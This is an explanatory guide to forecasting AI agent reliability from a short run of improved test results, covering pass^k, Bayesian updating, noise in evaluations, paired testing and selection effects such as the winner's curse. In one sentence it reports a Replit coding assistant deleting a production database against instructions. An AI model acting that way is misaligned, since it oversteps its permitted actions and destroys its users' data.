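# How to update forecasts of AI system reliability from a short run of improved performance

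## What is being forecast, and what a short run can mean

Forecasting an AI system's reliability means estimating, from its past results, how often it will do its task correctly in the future. This is harder just after the system's performance improves. A system that used to fail often has lately failed less, perhaps because its developers fixed something, and the forecaster has to weigh a few dozen good results against a much longer and worse record. People who buy, deploy or regulate AI systems often face this situation. It is usually a mistake to accept the recent success rate outright or to ignore it until more data comes in.

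Suppose an AI agent, meaning a language model that can use tools to carry out tasks, succeeded on 800 of 1,000 tasks (80%). Its developers then updated it, and it has since succeeded on 28 of 30 (93%). All the tasks, past and future, are ordinary customer requests, and the agent gets one attempt at each. What success rate should a forecaster expect over the next 1,000 tasks? The 30 results since the update are a short run, meaning there are too few of them to establish the new rate on their own.

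### What reliability measures

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, uses an international standard's definition of reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The conditions are easy to overlook, and many bad forecasts result from overlooking them. Here reliability means how often a system does its task correctly under stated conditions of use, and a forecaster can express it as a success probability or a failure rate.

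In the example, the natural measure is success per task. The same improvement looks bigger when measured in failures, which fell from 20 per hundred tasks to fewer than 7. A failure rate also needs a denominator that counts the opportunities to fail, such as tasks, miles or encounters. Engineers call this exposure. Central Connecticut State University course notes on Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering* distinguish the probability of failure on demand, which suits a system that gets occasional requests, from the rate of occurrence of failures, which suits one that handles a heavy stream of similar requests.

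Whether an agent appears to have improved can depend on whether exposure is counted in tasks or actions. Suppose an agent gets one action in fifty wrong, and a single wrong action ruins a task. It succeeds on 80% of eleven-action tasks (0.98 to the 11th power) and 92% of four-action tasks. The agent looks much better per task on the shorter tasks, even though its error rate per action is still 2%.

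Then there is the question of whether the agent can do the same thing twice. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on customer-service work, introduced a measure for this called pass^k: the probability that a system succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. If the agent's success probabilities on M tasks are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_M, and the attempts are independent, then

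pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Mᵏ) / M

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they succeed on a given task. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time on each of two tasks, while agent B always succeeds on one and succeeds 60% of the time on the other. Both average 80%, but A's pass^5, the chance that all five attempts at a task succeed, is 0.8⁵, or 33%, while B's is the average of 1 and 0.6⁵, or 54%. As k grows, A's pass^k approaches zero and B's approaches 50%. A customer who uses B only for the task it always completes can stop checking its work, but A's work needs checking on both tasks.

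Real systems differ in just this way. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each task twenty times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3% and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4%, which is close to a tie. But Astra succeeded on all twenty attempts at 231 of the tasks, and Kimi-K3 at only 68. (Astra also had far more tasks it never got right, 147 against 31.)

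A model's consistency also does not carry over from one kind of work to another. On the financial-audit tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same developer, both averaged 0.44, but Sol was more consistent, with a pass^8 of 0.18 to Astra's 0.13. On the business tasks of Li and colleagues, Astra was more consistent, and Sol succeeded twenty times out of twenty on only 82 tasks.

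Raising the average to the kth power generally gives a different quantity from the one repeated runs measure, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. For example, 0.44 to the 8th power is about 0.001, far below 0.18 or 0.13. Even for a single task, the calculation is valid only if attempts are independent, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cautions that they are often coupled. If a tool goes down for an hour, every attempt in that hour fails.

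The running example has only one attempt per task, so 800 successes in 1,000 could come from an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task, or from one that always handles four-fifths of the tasks and never handles the rest. The agent's pass^5 could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 80%. The forecast for the total number of successes in the next thousand tasks is the same in both cases, but the forecast for a customer who brings the same request every week is different.

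A success rate also counts a formatting slip and a deleted database as one failure each. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores consistency, robustness to altered conditions, predictability of failure and severity of harm separately from accuracy, and finds that these have improved less than accuracy. The running example uses success per task because that makes the arithmetic easiest to follow.

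### A forecast for the test or for the field

A forecast needs a stated target, and there are at least three to choose from. In February 2026, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguished two of them. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. More testing on the same questions improves estimates of benchmark accuracy much more than estimates of generalized accuracy. Milletarì and Kundu explain that evaluators can estimate an agent's average on a fixed set of tasks as precisely as they like by rerunning those tasks, but will still be uncertain about tasks outside the set.

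Performance in the field is even further removed from test results, because the conditions change as well as the questions. The simulated customers in Li and colleagues' tests are designed to be cooperative. They don't misremember their order numbers, change their minds halfway through or get fed up after the third failed attempt, and Li and colleagues state that their pass rates describe performance with that sort of user. Rabanser and colleagues list cases where agents that had looked capable failed once people relied on them, including a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database against instructions.

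The comparison in the example depends on the assumption that every task is an ordinary customer request, which a forecaster has to check in practice. If the 800 out of 1,000 had come from customers and the 28 out of 30 from the developers' own test suite, the two percentages would measure different things, and no statistical method applied to the counts alone could fix that.

### Four readings of 28 out of 30

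The simplest explanation is that the agent still succeeds on 80% of tasks and got lucky on these thirty. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that when identical agents ran a 500-task coding benchmark ten times, their best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Luck can shift a score much more on thirty tasks than on 500. If luck explains the whole improvement, the right forecast is about 80%. The new results still belong in the record, but they raise the overall success rate only to 80.4% (828 out of 1,030).

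Someone may also have picked the thirty results because they were good. Suppose the developers check the agent's record every day and write to their customers only when the last thirty tasks look impressive. The customers will then hear only about impressive runs, however reliable the agent is. A less obvious case is when developers make a fix after a very bad week, since the following week would probably have been better with or without it. These are selection effects, biases that arise when someone picks out a result, or makes a fix, because of the score itself. The forecast is again about 80%, but this time the forecaster can't add the thirty results to the record at face value, because the runs nobody mentioned are missing.

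If the test has changed, the higher score can be real even though the agent is the same. Milletarì and Kundu give an example with two kinds of task, on which an agent succeeds 20% and 80% of the time. If three-quarters of the tasks are the hard kind, the agent's overall rate is 35%. If the mix is reversed, the same agent scores 65%. The harness, meaning the software, tools and settings that evaluators use to run and score a model, can matter just as much. Bjarnason and colleagues measured the coding model Devstral-2 at 63.5% with one harness and 34.9% with another, on the same 500 tasks. Under this reading, the correct forecast depends on whether the next thousand tasks will resemble the old thousand or the recent thirty.

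Finally, the system may really have changed: the update removed some cause of failure, and the underlying rate is now higher than 80%. The forecast should then rise, though a real change rarely affects all tasks equally. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on business tasks. On 104 banking-support tasks, its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, well outside the margin of error. Its measured success rate rose on 69 of those tasks but fell on 28. Some of the declines will be noise, since only 46 of the 104 tasks showed a change, up or down, that was clearly distinguishable from chance. Still, the update made the agent worse for any customer whose requests fall among the tasks with real declines, even though the average improved.

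These readings can all be true at once. The update might have lifted the agent from 80% to 86%, the thirty tasks might have been slightly easier than usual, the agent might have been lucky on one or two of them, and the developers might have mentioned the result only because all this added up to 93%. The parts of the 13-point gain would then last for different lengths of time. The part due to the update should persist until something else changes, the part due to easier tasks will last as long as the tasks stay easier, and the part due to luck won't carry over to later tasks.

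### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule is the standard way to turn a mixture of readings like this into a forecast. The prior is the forecaster's probability for each reading before taking the new results into account. The likelihood is how probable those results would be if a given reading were true. The rule combines the two to give the posterior, the forecaster's probability for each reading afterwards.

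For two competing hypotheses the rule is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Odds of 1 to 4 in favour of a hypothesis mean a probability of 20%. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two likelihoods, or how many times more probable the observed results are under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose for simplicity that the update either did nothing, so the agent still succeeds on 80% of tasks, or halved its failures, so it now succeeds on 90%. The probability of scoring exactly 28 out of 30 is 3.4% for an 80% agent and 22.8% for a 90% agent, which gives a Bayes factor of about 6.8 in favour of the update. A forecaster who gave the update a 20% chance of working started at odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 6.8 raises those odds to 1.7 to 1, or a probability of 63%. The forecast success rate for the next thousand tasks is the average of the two rates, weighted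 by their probabilities: 0.63 × 90% + 0.37 × 80%, or about 86%.

That factor of 6.8 assumes a fair test and a run that nobody picked out. Suppose instead that the thirty tasks were easy enough for the old version to succeed on 90% of them and an improved version on 95%. The old version would then score exactly 28 with probability 22.8% and the improved one with probability 25.9%, so the Bayes factor drops to 1.1. The score is the same and the claimed improvement still halves the failures, but the run now provides almost no evidence of that improvement.

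A more familiar calculation finds how often a steady 80% agent would score 28 or more out of 30, which is about 4.4% of the time (3.4% for exactly 28, 0.9% for 29 and 0.1% for 30). Since 4.4% is below the customary 5% threshold, many analysts would call the improvement statistically significant. Some would also conclude that the improvement has a 4.4% chance of being luck, and therefore a better than 95% chance of being real.

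This last step is wrong. The 4.4% is the probability of scoring 28 or more *if nothing has changed*. Calculating it requires assuming that the agent still has an 80% success rate, so it can't also be the probability that this assumption is true. If the update had only changed the colour of the agent's settings page, the agent would still have had a 4.4% chance of scoring 28 or more, and we would be right to attribute such a score to luck.

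The 4.4% doesn't account for how plausible the improvement was beforehand or how well a real improvement would explain the score. In the two-possibility example, a forecaster who gave the update a 50% chance of working ends up with a 13% probability that the agent is still at 80%. A forecaster who gave it a 20% chance ends up with 37%, and one who gave it a 5% chance, after seeing nineteen out of twenty such updates do nothing, ends up with 74%. Their forecasts for the next thousand tasks are about 887, 863 and 826 successes, respectively.

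## How much AI test scores vary by chance

The 4.4% calculation treated the thirty tasks as tosses of a coin that lands on "success" 80% of the time. Real test scores vary by chance for several reasons, some of which don't behave like coin tosses. Thirty other customers might have sent easier or harder requests. Language models choose each word partly at random, so an agent can succeed on a request once and fail on the same request an hour later. Even without that randomness, rounding differences in the hardware, a slow tool, or a reordered list of search results can change what the agent writes. If the update involved retraining the model, chance also affected how good the new version was.

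### The standard error of a success rate

The standard error is the usual measure of how far a score tends to fall from the rate it estimates. For n independent tasks and a success rate p,

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, the standard error of its score is 1.3 percentage points on a 1,000-task test and 7.3 points on a 30-task test. On a large test, about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

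A forecaster comparing two versions has to allow for the error in both scores. For independent scores, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If both versions of the example agent really succeed 80% of the time, the standard error is 7.4 points, and the observed gain of 13.3 points is 1.8 times that. Almost all of the error comes from the thirty new tasks, so the standard error would still be 7.3 points if the old record were a million tasks long.

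These are textbook formulas, but until recently AI developers rarely reported standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply the formulas to language models. It treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population, so the standard error describes uncertainty about a model's accuracy across that population, not its accuracy on the test's particular questions.

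### Different tasks and repeated runs

Miller splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into two parts. If the agent's success probability on task i is pᵢ, and its average across tasks is p, then

- task variance = the average of (pᵢ − p)²
- run variance = the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)
- variance of the score = (task variance + run variance / K) / n, when the agent attempts each of n tasks K times

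Task variance produces task-sampling noise, the variation in score from which tasks happened to be in the test. Run variance produces run-to-run noise, the variation in score when the same agent repeats the same test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise, respectively.

Here are three agents that all average 80%, with their standard errors on a thirty-task test:

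| Agent | Task variance | Run variance | SE, one run | SE, four runs | SE, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 0 | 0.16 | 7.3 points | 3.7 | 0 |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, 60% chance on the rest | 0.04 | 0.12 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Always succeeds on four-fifths, never on the rest | 0.16 | 0 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

After a single run, the three agents' success rates are equally uncertain. Enough reruns would determine the first agent's rate exactly but add no information about the third's. For the second agent, attempting 120 different tasks once each gives a standard error of 3.7 points, the same error that would remain after rerunning the original thirty indefinitely. New tasks are more useful than reruns for estimating one agent's success rate on a wide range of work.

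The spread of scores across repeated runs therefore captures only part of the uncertainty in a score. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. If both models give the same answers every time, run-to-run noise is zero, but another set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order, because each score has a standard error of 5 points. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, for basing its confidence intervals on run-to-run noise alone.

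Evaluators who want to measure run-to-run noise should keep the result of every task, not only the total for each run. In a simulation that Wang describes, with 100 questions and five answers to each, a noise estimate from the five totals was about 500 times more variable than one from the individual answers.

### How identical runs drift apart

Bjarnason and colleagues collected the largest set of repeated runs described here. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects. An agent edits the code to fix each issue, and automated tests check the result. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word). They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories, or complete records of an agent's attempt at a task.

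The 2.2- to 6.0-point gaps between the best and worst of ten runs correspond to standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The gaps are larger than the standard deviations because they compare the luckiest run with the unluckiest. Two random runs of a configuration with a standard deviation of 1.5 points would typically differ by about 2 points, which is still as large as many of the improvements that developers announce.

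The standard deviation was no lower at temperature 0 in any of the six pairings of model and harness, and it was higher in four. At temperature 0, a model always picks the token, or word fragment, that it rates most probable, so it would give the same answer every time if its calculations always came out exactly the same. But computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which varies with the hardware and with the other requests the server is processing. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last decimal place can change which one the model picks.

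One changed token can affect the rest of a run because the model chooses each token based on all the earlier ones. For one of the models, DeepSWE-preview, half of the paired runs had diverged by the 5th token at its normal temperature, and by the 56th at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two temperature-0 runs that were identical for 93 tokens on a task in Django, a web framework. In the first run, the model then wrote that it would search for a particular class, and in the second, that it would check the source code. In the first, it searched a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, saw more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

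An AI system can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another, and this happens often enough to matter to a customer. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% on all five, so its results varied between attempts on more than a third of the tasks.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to remove this noise because it can also change how well the agent works. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0 in the other harness. Miller shows that lowering the temperature can also turn run-to-run noise, which averaging repeated runs would remove, into task-sampling noise that remains after averaging. On a true-or-false question, a model that answers correctly 60% of the time at normal temperature will always be right at temperature 0, and one that answers correctly 40% of the time will always be wrong.

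Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one harness, so the standard error of a single 500-task run is about 2.2 points. The standard deviation across the ten runs was 1.1 points. Subtracting the variances leaves about 1.9 points of task-sampling noise, which the spread across runs doesn't include because every run used the same tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs it takes to detect an improvement. Power is the probability that a test will detect an improvement of a given size if the improvement is real. For a 5% significance threshold and 80% power, each version needs about

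runs = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and Δ is the improvement. At the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. At the lowest σ they observed, 0.7 points, 8 runs are enough for a 1-point gain. The calculation covers run-to-run noise only, so it applies to gains on those 500 tasks.

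A forecaster who can't do ten runs can still roughly estimate the noise from two. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, point out that the share of tasks on which two identical runs disagree is, on average, twice the run variance. When they repeated a 400-case test through commercial services, 13.8% of the outcomes changed for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. If outcomes vary independently, 13.8% disagreement means a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points on 400 tasks and 4.8 points on 30.

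### When results aren't independent

All of these standard errors assume that task results are independent, but they are often correlated. If ten customers sent three requests each, and each customer's requests succeed or fail together, the thirty results contain only ten independent pieces of information. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the standard error is then 12.6 percentage points instead of 7.3.

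Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller's remedy is to add the correlations within each cluster to the variance:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different tasks i and j in the same cluster. Here sᵢ is the score on task i, and s̄ is the average score. When results within clusters are unrelated, the extra term is about zero. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for one of Anthropic's models was three times the ordinary one. On another reading test, RACE-H, the clustered error was only 10% larger, so it is better to calculate it than to assume it will be much larger.

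The way evaluators run a test can also link tasks, even ones from unrelated customers. Bounite and Iklassov studied a benchmark in which one random seed, a number that starts off a computer's random choices, set the order in which agents saw their tools in all 400 cases. Two runs with the same seed gave identical results on a server they had set up to be deterministic. Changing only the seed altered up to 17% of one model's outcomes, but its overall score moved by at most 5 points because many of the changes cancelled out.

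When all cases shared one seed, the variance of the overall score was, on average across seven models, 1.7 times what independent cases would produce. A simulation of independent cases gave a ratio that high only 1.6% of the time. When each case had its own random ordering, the ratio was 0.9. A variance 1.7 times as large makes the standard error about 30% larger, so an evaluator who assumed independence would be overconfident. An evaluator who reran the test with the same seed might be even more overconfident, since the reruns would all agree.

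### What retraining adds

If the developers changed only the agent's instructions or tools, the underlying model is unchanged. If they retrained the model, they also used a new training seed, which affects things like the starting values of some parameters and the order of the training examples.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed, and scored each version on 1,000 questions. The results were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between best and worst was larger than any effect they had measured in single runs of different training data and methods. The usual margin of sampling error for a test of that size, which they put at 3.4 points either way, doesn't include variation between seeds. Formatting seems to account for part of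 the low score, since the weakest model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos work for a company that builds Greek language models, and they tested seeds on only one training setup. They also had only three runs, so by their own calculation the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Wang's results suggest that the amount of noise varies a lot between tests. When he compared models that differed only in their training seed, he found more significant differences on one benchmark than chance on the questions would explain, and fewer on another.

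A model that comes out of training unusually good by luck stays that good until the developers replace it, whereas luck on particular tasks doesn't last. A forecaster predicting this version's next thousand tasks therefore doesn't need to subtract the effect of the training seed. The seed does matter to someone who wants to know whether the new training method works, or who expects the next version to keep the gain. To find out with 80% power, they would need to compare several models trained with each method, which few developers can afford.

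### An interval for 28 out of 30

Uncertainty is often reported as a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the observed score. For a score of 28 out of 30, the estimated standard error is 4.6 points and the interval runs from 84.4% to 102.3%. The upper limit is impossible because no agent can succeed on more than 100% of its tasks.

The method relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. With only thirty results and a true success rate near 100%, the distribution of scores is lopsided, because a score can fall much further below the true rate than it can rise above it. The formula also estimates the standard error from the score itself, so a lucky score makes the interval too narrow as well as too high. If the agent had succeeded on all thirty tasks, the interval would have run from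 100% to 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested bell-curve intervals on tens of thousands of simulated evaluations with known success rates. On tests with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. That figure is an average over success rates from 0 to 100%, and the intervals miss much more often near either end. For an agent with a true rate of 95% on a thirty-task test, the interval contains the true rate only 78% of the time. Most of the misses come from perfect scores, which such an agent gets on about one test in five.

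Three alternatives are easy to compute. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval uses binomial probabilities directly and tends to be a little too wide. The simplest Bayesian method starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 28 successes and 2 failures, it gives a Beta(29, 3) posterior distribution, whose parameters are the successes plus one and the failures plus one.

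| Method | 95% interval for 28 out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | 84.4% to 102.3% |
| Wilson | 78.7% to 98.2% |
| Exact | 77.9% to 99.2% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 78.6% to 98.0% |

The choice of interval changes the conclusion here, because the old success rate of 80% lies well outside the bell-curve interval but inside the other three. (This is consistent with the earlier 4.4%, since a two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% at each end and is therefore a stricter test.) Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single small test. Both describe the thirty results alone, before the forecaster combines them with the thousand older ones. If the thirty tasks also come in clusters, Miller's correction isn't a safe fix, since Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered bell-curve intervals also fail on small tests.

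### Comparing versions on the same tasks

So far the old and new versions have faced different tasks, and some of the difference between their scores could be a difference in difficulty. Running both versions on the same tasks removes much of that noise. The standard error of the difference becomes

SE(new − old) = √(SE_new² + SE_old² − 2r × SE_new × SE_old)

where r is the correlation between the two versions' results across tasks. The more the two versions succeed and fail on the same tasks, the smaller the error.

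Suppose the old version succeeds on 240 of 300 tasks (80%) and the new one on 255 (85%). If each version were tested on a separate set of 300 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 3.1 points. The 95% interval for the 5-point gain would run from about −1 to 11, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

Now suppose both versions were tested on the same 300 tasks, and the new version passed 25 that the old one failed and failed 10 that the old one passed. The correlation between their results is 0.61, which reduces the standard error to 2.0 points and narrows the interval to between 1 and 9. A second check uses only the 35 tasks whose results changed. If the update had made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur only 1.7% of the time.

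Repeated runs are more useful in a paired comparison than for a single agent. Tasks that are hard for the old version are usually hard for the new one too, so most of the task-sampling noise cancels. Run-to-run noise is often the larger part of what remains, and averaging over several runs reduces it. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, using two typical models that solve about half of them. If each model gets different problems and one attempt at each, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be significant. Giving both models the same problems lowers that threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

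Wang found this pattern on most of the tests he examined. On a code-reasoning test at a low temperature, however, task-sampling noise was larger than run-to-run noise even after pairing, so extra runs would have helped less.

### Checking a claimed fix

To find out whether the update worked, the buyer of the example agent first needs to calculate how likely the planned test is to detect an improvement. If the update halved the failures, so that the agent now succeeds on 90% of tasks, it would score 28 or more out of 30 only 41% of the time. A buyer who had decided in advance to accept the fix only at that score would probably have rejected a fix that worked.

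A better test runs both versions on the same tasks, several times each. Using the two parts of the variance, the standard error of the measured gain is

√((task variance of the gain + (run variance of old + run variance of new) / K) / n)

and for 80% power at the 5% threshold it should be no more than the gain divided by 2.8. The buyer has to guess the variances at first. Say the old version always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest, and the fix raises that 60% to 80%. The two run variances are 0.12 and 0.08, and since the gain is 20 points on half the tasks and zero on the others, its task variance is 0.01. With thirty tasks, the buyer needs eight runs of each version. With a hundred tasks, two runs of each are enough, and the total number of attempts falls from 480 to 400.

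Before paying for the full test, the buyer can run the old version twice and count the tasks whose outcome changes. On these assumptions, about a quarter of the outcomes should change. If many more do, the full test needs more runs.

The tasks should be a new sample of ordinary customer requests, chosen before either version has attempted them. The thirty tasks that produced the 28 successes are unsuitable, because the new version's good luck on them may be what prompted the test. The next section covers other problems caused by picking out good results. Requests that change something, such as refunds, have to run on a copy of the company's systems so that every attempt starts from the same state.

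The buyer should then alternate the two versions, or randomise their order, instead of finishing all the old runs before starting the new ones. Otherwise a tool outage or a change at the model's provider could affect only one version. Using the same servers for both also helps, because Bounite and Iklassov found that two servers with identical settings and the same seed differed on as many as 116 of 397 outcomes. They also recommend giving both versions the same random orderings, with a separate ordering for each task. In their tests, one change to an agent's prompt seemed to lower the score by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another. Across eight matched pairs of runs, the same change lowered the score every time, by 4.8 points on average.

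Matched pairs also allow a simple check that doesn't depend on tasks being independent. If the update did nothing, the old version is as likely as the new one to score higher in each pair of runs. The buyer can reverse the sign of the gain in every possible combination of pairs and see how often the total is at least as far from zero as the one observed. With eight pairs there are 256 combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or 0.8%. With five pairs the smallest is 6.3%, which misses the 5% threshold even if the new version wins every time. The check covers only the tasks in the test, so the buyer still needs the standard error across tasks to judge whether the gain extends to other requests.

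Smaller improvements take many more runs to confirm. If the fix removed a quarter of the failures instead of half, raising the agent's score from 80% to 85%, each version would need 32 runs of the thirty-task test instead of eight.

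## When the score improves but the system does not

More runs reduce run-to-run noise, and more tasks reduce task-sampling noise. Neither helps if someone picked the results because they were good, if the test became easier, or if the developers trained the agent on the answers. In those cases, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate that still overstates the improvement.

### Fixes that follow a bad spell

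Developers usually fix an agent after it has done badly. Suppose the example agent has a constant 80% chance of success on each task. Its developers review results in windows of 30 tasks and release a fix whenever a window has 20 or fewer successes, which happens by chance in about one window in sixteen. The success rate averages 64.5% in those windows and 80% in the windows that follow. A fix that does nothing will therefore seem to add more than 15 points on average, and the score will rise after at least 94% of such fixes.

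An unusually bad result is usually due partly to bad luck, which is unlikely to be as bad the next time, so the next score tends to be better even if the system has not changed. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean.

The same thing happens, less visibly, when developers retest known failures. Say an agent fails 200 of its first 1,000 tasks, and the developers update it and run those 200 again. If the agent had an 80% chance of success on every task, it would succeed on about 160 of them without any update. If it always succeeded on half of all tasks and had a 60% chance on the rest, it would succeed on about 120. Each recovered task would be evidence that the update worked only if the agent failed the same tasks every time. The developers could therefore truthfully announce that the agent now handles 80% of its known failures even if the update had no effect.

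Developers can check whether a fix helped by rerunning the old version on the same 200 tasks. If the agent is already in use, they can give the fix to a random half of customers and keep the rest on the old version. Both halves will recover equally from bad luck or a temporary problem such as a tool outage, so a lasting difference between them is evidence about the fix. If everyone already has the fix, the forecaster should at least compare the new results with the long record instead of the bad spell. One such spell among the agent's 1,000 earlier tasks lowers their average by only half a point.

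### The best of many results

People also pick out results for being good. An unchanged 80% agent scores 28 or more out of 30 only 4.4% of the time, but across ten separate windows the chance that at least one score is that high is

1 − (1 − 0.044)¹⁰ ≈ 36%

The best of the ten windows averages 90.5%. Checking every stretch of thirty consecutive tasks, rather than only the ten separate ones, makes finding an impressive score even more likely. This is the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

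Suppose the developers tested the updated agent on ten windows and reported only the best, 28 out of 30. The probability that the best window is exactly 28 is 26% for an 80% agent and 13% for a 90% agent, because a 90% agent would usually score 29 or 30 at least once in ten windows. The Bayes factor is now 0.48, down from 6.8 when the run was the only one, so the same score is mild evidence against the update. A forecaster who gave the update a 20% chance of working should lower that to 11% and expect a success rate of about 81%. The buyer should ask how many windows there were, and preferably see all of them.

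Public leaderboards select winners in much the same way. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates top scores. For SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task coding test, they ranked all 173 entries on each of thousands of random samples of 268 tasks. They measured how far each sample's winner scored above its own result on the full test, averaged these gaps, and scaled the average down because a 500-task test is less noisy. The two tied leaders had scored 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

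Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a test of only 50 tasks. Scores near the bottom tend to be too low for the same reason. To check the method, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark's tasks in half, picked the leader on one half and scored it on the other. The leader's first score was about 2.4 points too high on average, and the correction reduced the error to 0.7. They estimate that halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

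Developers can produce a winner's curse on their own by trying many prompts on the same questions and reporting the best score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called SIREN, which estimates how well the whole procedure of searching for a good version and then deploying it would work on new tasks. SIREN freezes the shortlist of candidate versions produced by the search, then randomly splits a separate pool of questions in half. It uses the candidates' scores on one half to decide how much weight each candidate gets, and applies those weights to their scores on the other half. It averages the results over ten different splits. It then randomly reweights the questions to calculate a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the choice of candidate and the scores.

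In a simulation with 500 questions, Zhang and colleagues gave every candidate the same true success rate, about 60%. Reporting the best score among 3 candidates overstated that rate by 1.5 points, and among 50 candidates by 4.0 points. SIREN's error never exceeded 0.4 points. When one team had 50 candidates and another had 3, the team with 50 reported the higher score 94% of the time, although its candidates were no better. Adding an ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't solve the problem. In a related simulation, the interval around the best of 50 contained the true rate only 49% of the time.

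Their results with real models are harder to interpret. They tested eleven open-weight models on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and the best candidate's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's target. Most of that gap seems to come from SIREN's weighting rather than luck. In these experiments, SIREN gave a candidate that scored 40% only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scored 30%, so its target was close to a plain average of the shortlist, which a good candidate should beat. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the performance on new questions that it was meant to predict, the best-of scores were off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's by 0.24. With at most ten candidates and over 1,100 questions, luck could raise the top score only slightly.

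A buyer who plans to deploy one version wants to know how good that version is, rather than how good the shortlist is on average. The simplest remedy is to choose the version using one set of tasks and report its score on another. The second set must be new each time, because developers who keep adjusting the agent after seeing its score on the same held-out tasks are selecting on those tasks too.

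Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined 139 model releases from eleven developers in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. Some of these are specialised tests that wouldn't suit other models, and the count leaves out technical documents, where developers may report more results. But readers of the announcements can't tell whether a developer left out a benchmark because it was irrelevant or because the model scored badly. A simple check is to ask for the new model's score on every benchmark reported for the previous release.

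### Stopping while the score is high

A tester can also get a misleading result from a single run by deciding when to end it based on the results so far, which statisticians call optional stopping. Suppose someone tests for a difference at the 5% level, checks the results at ten evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the difference is significant. If there is no real difference, they will still report one about 19% of the time. If they keep checking indefinitely, they are certain to find a significant result eventually.

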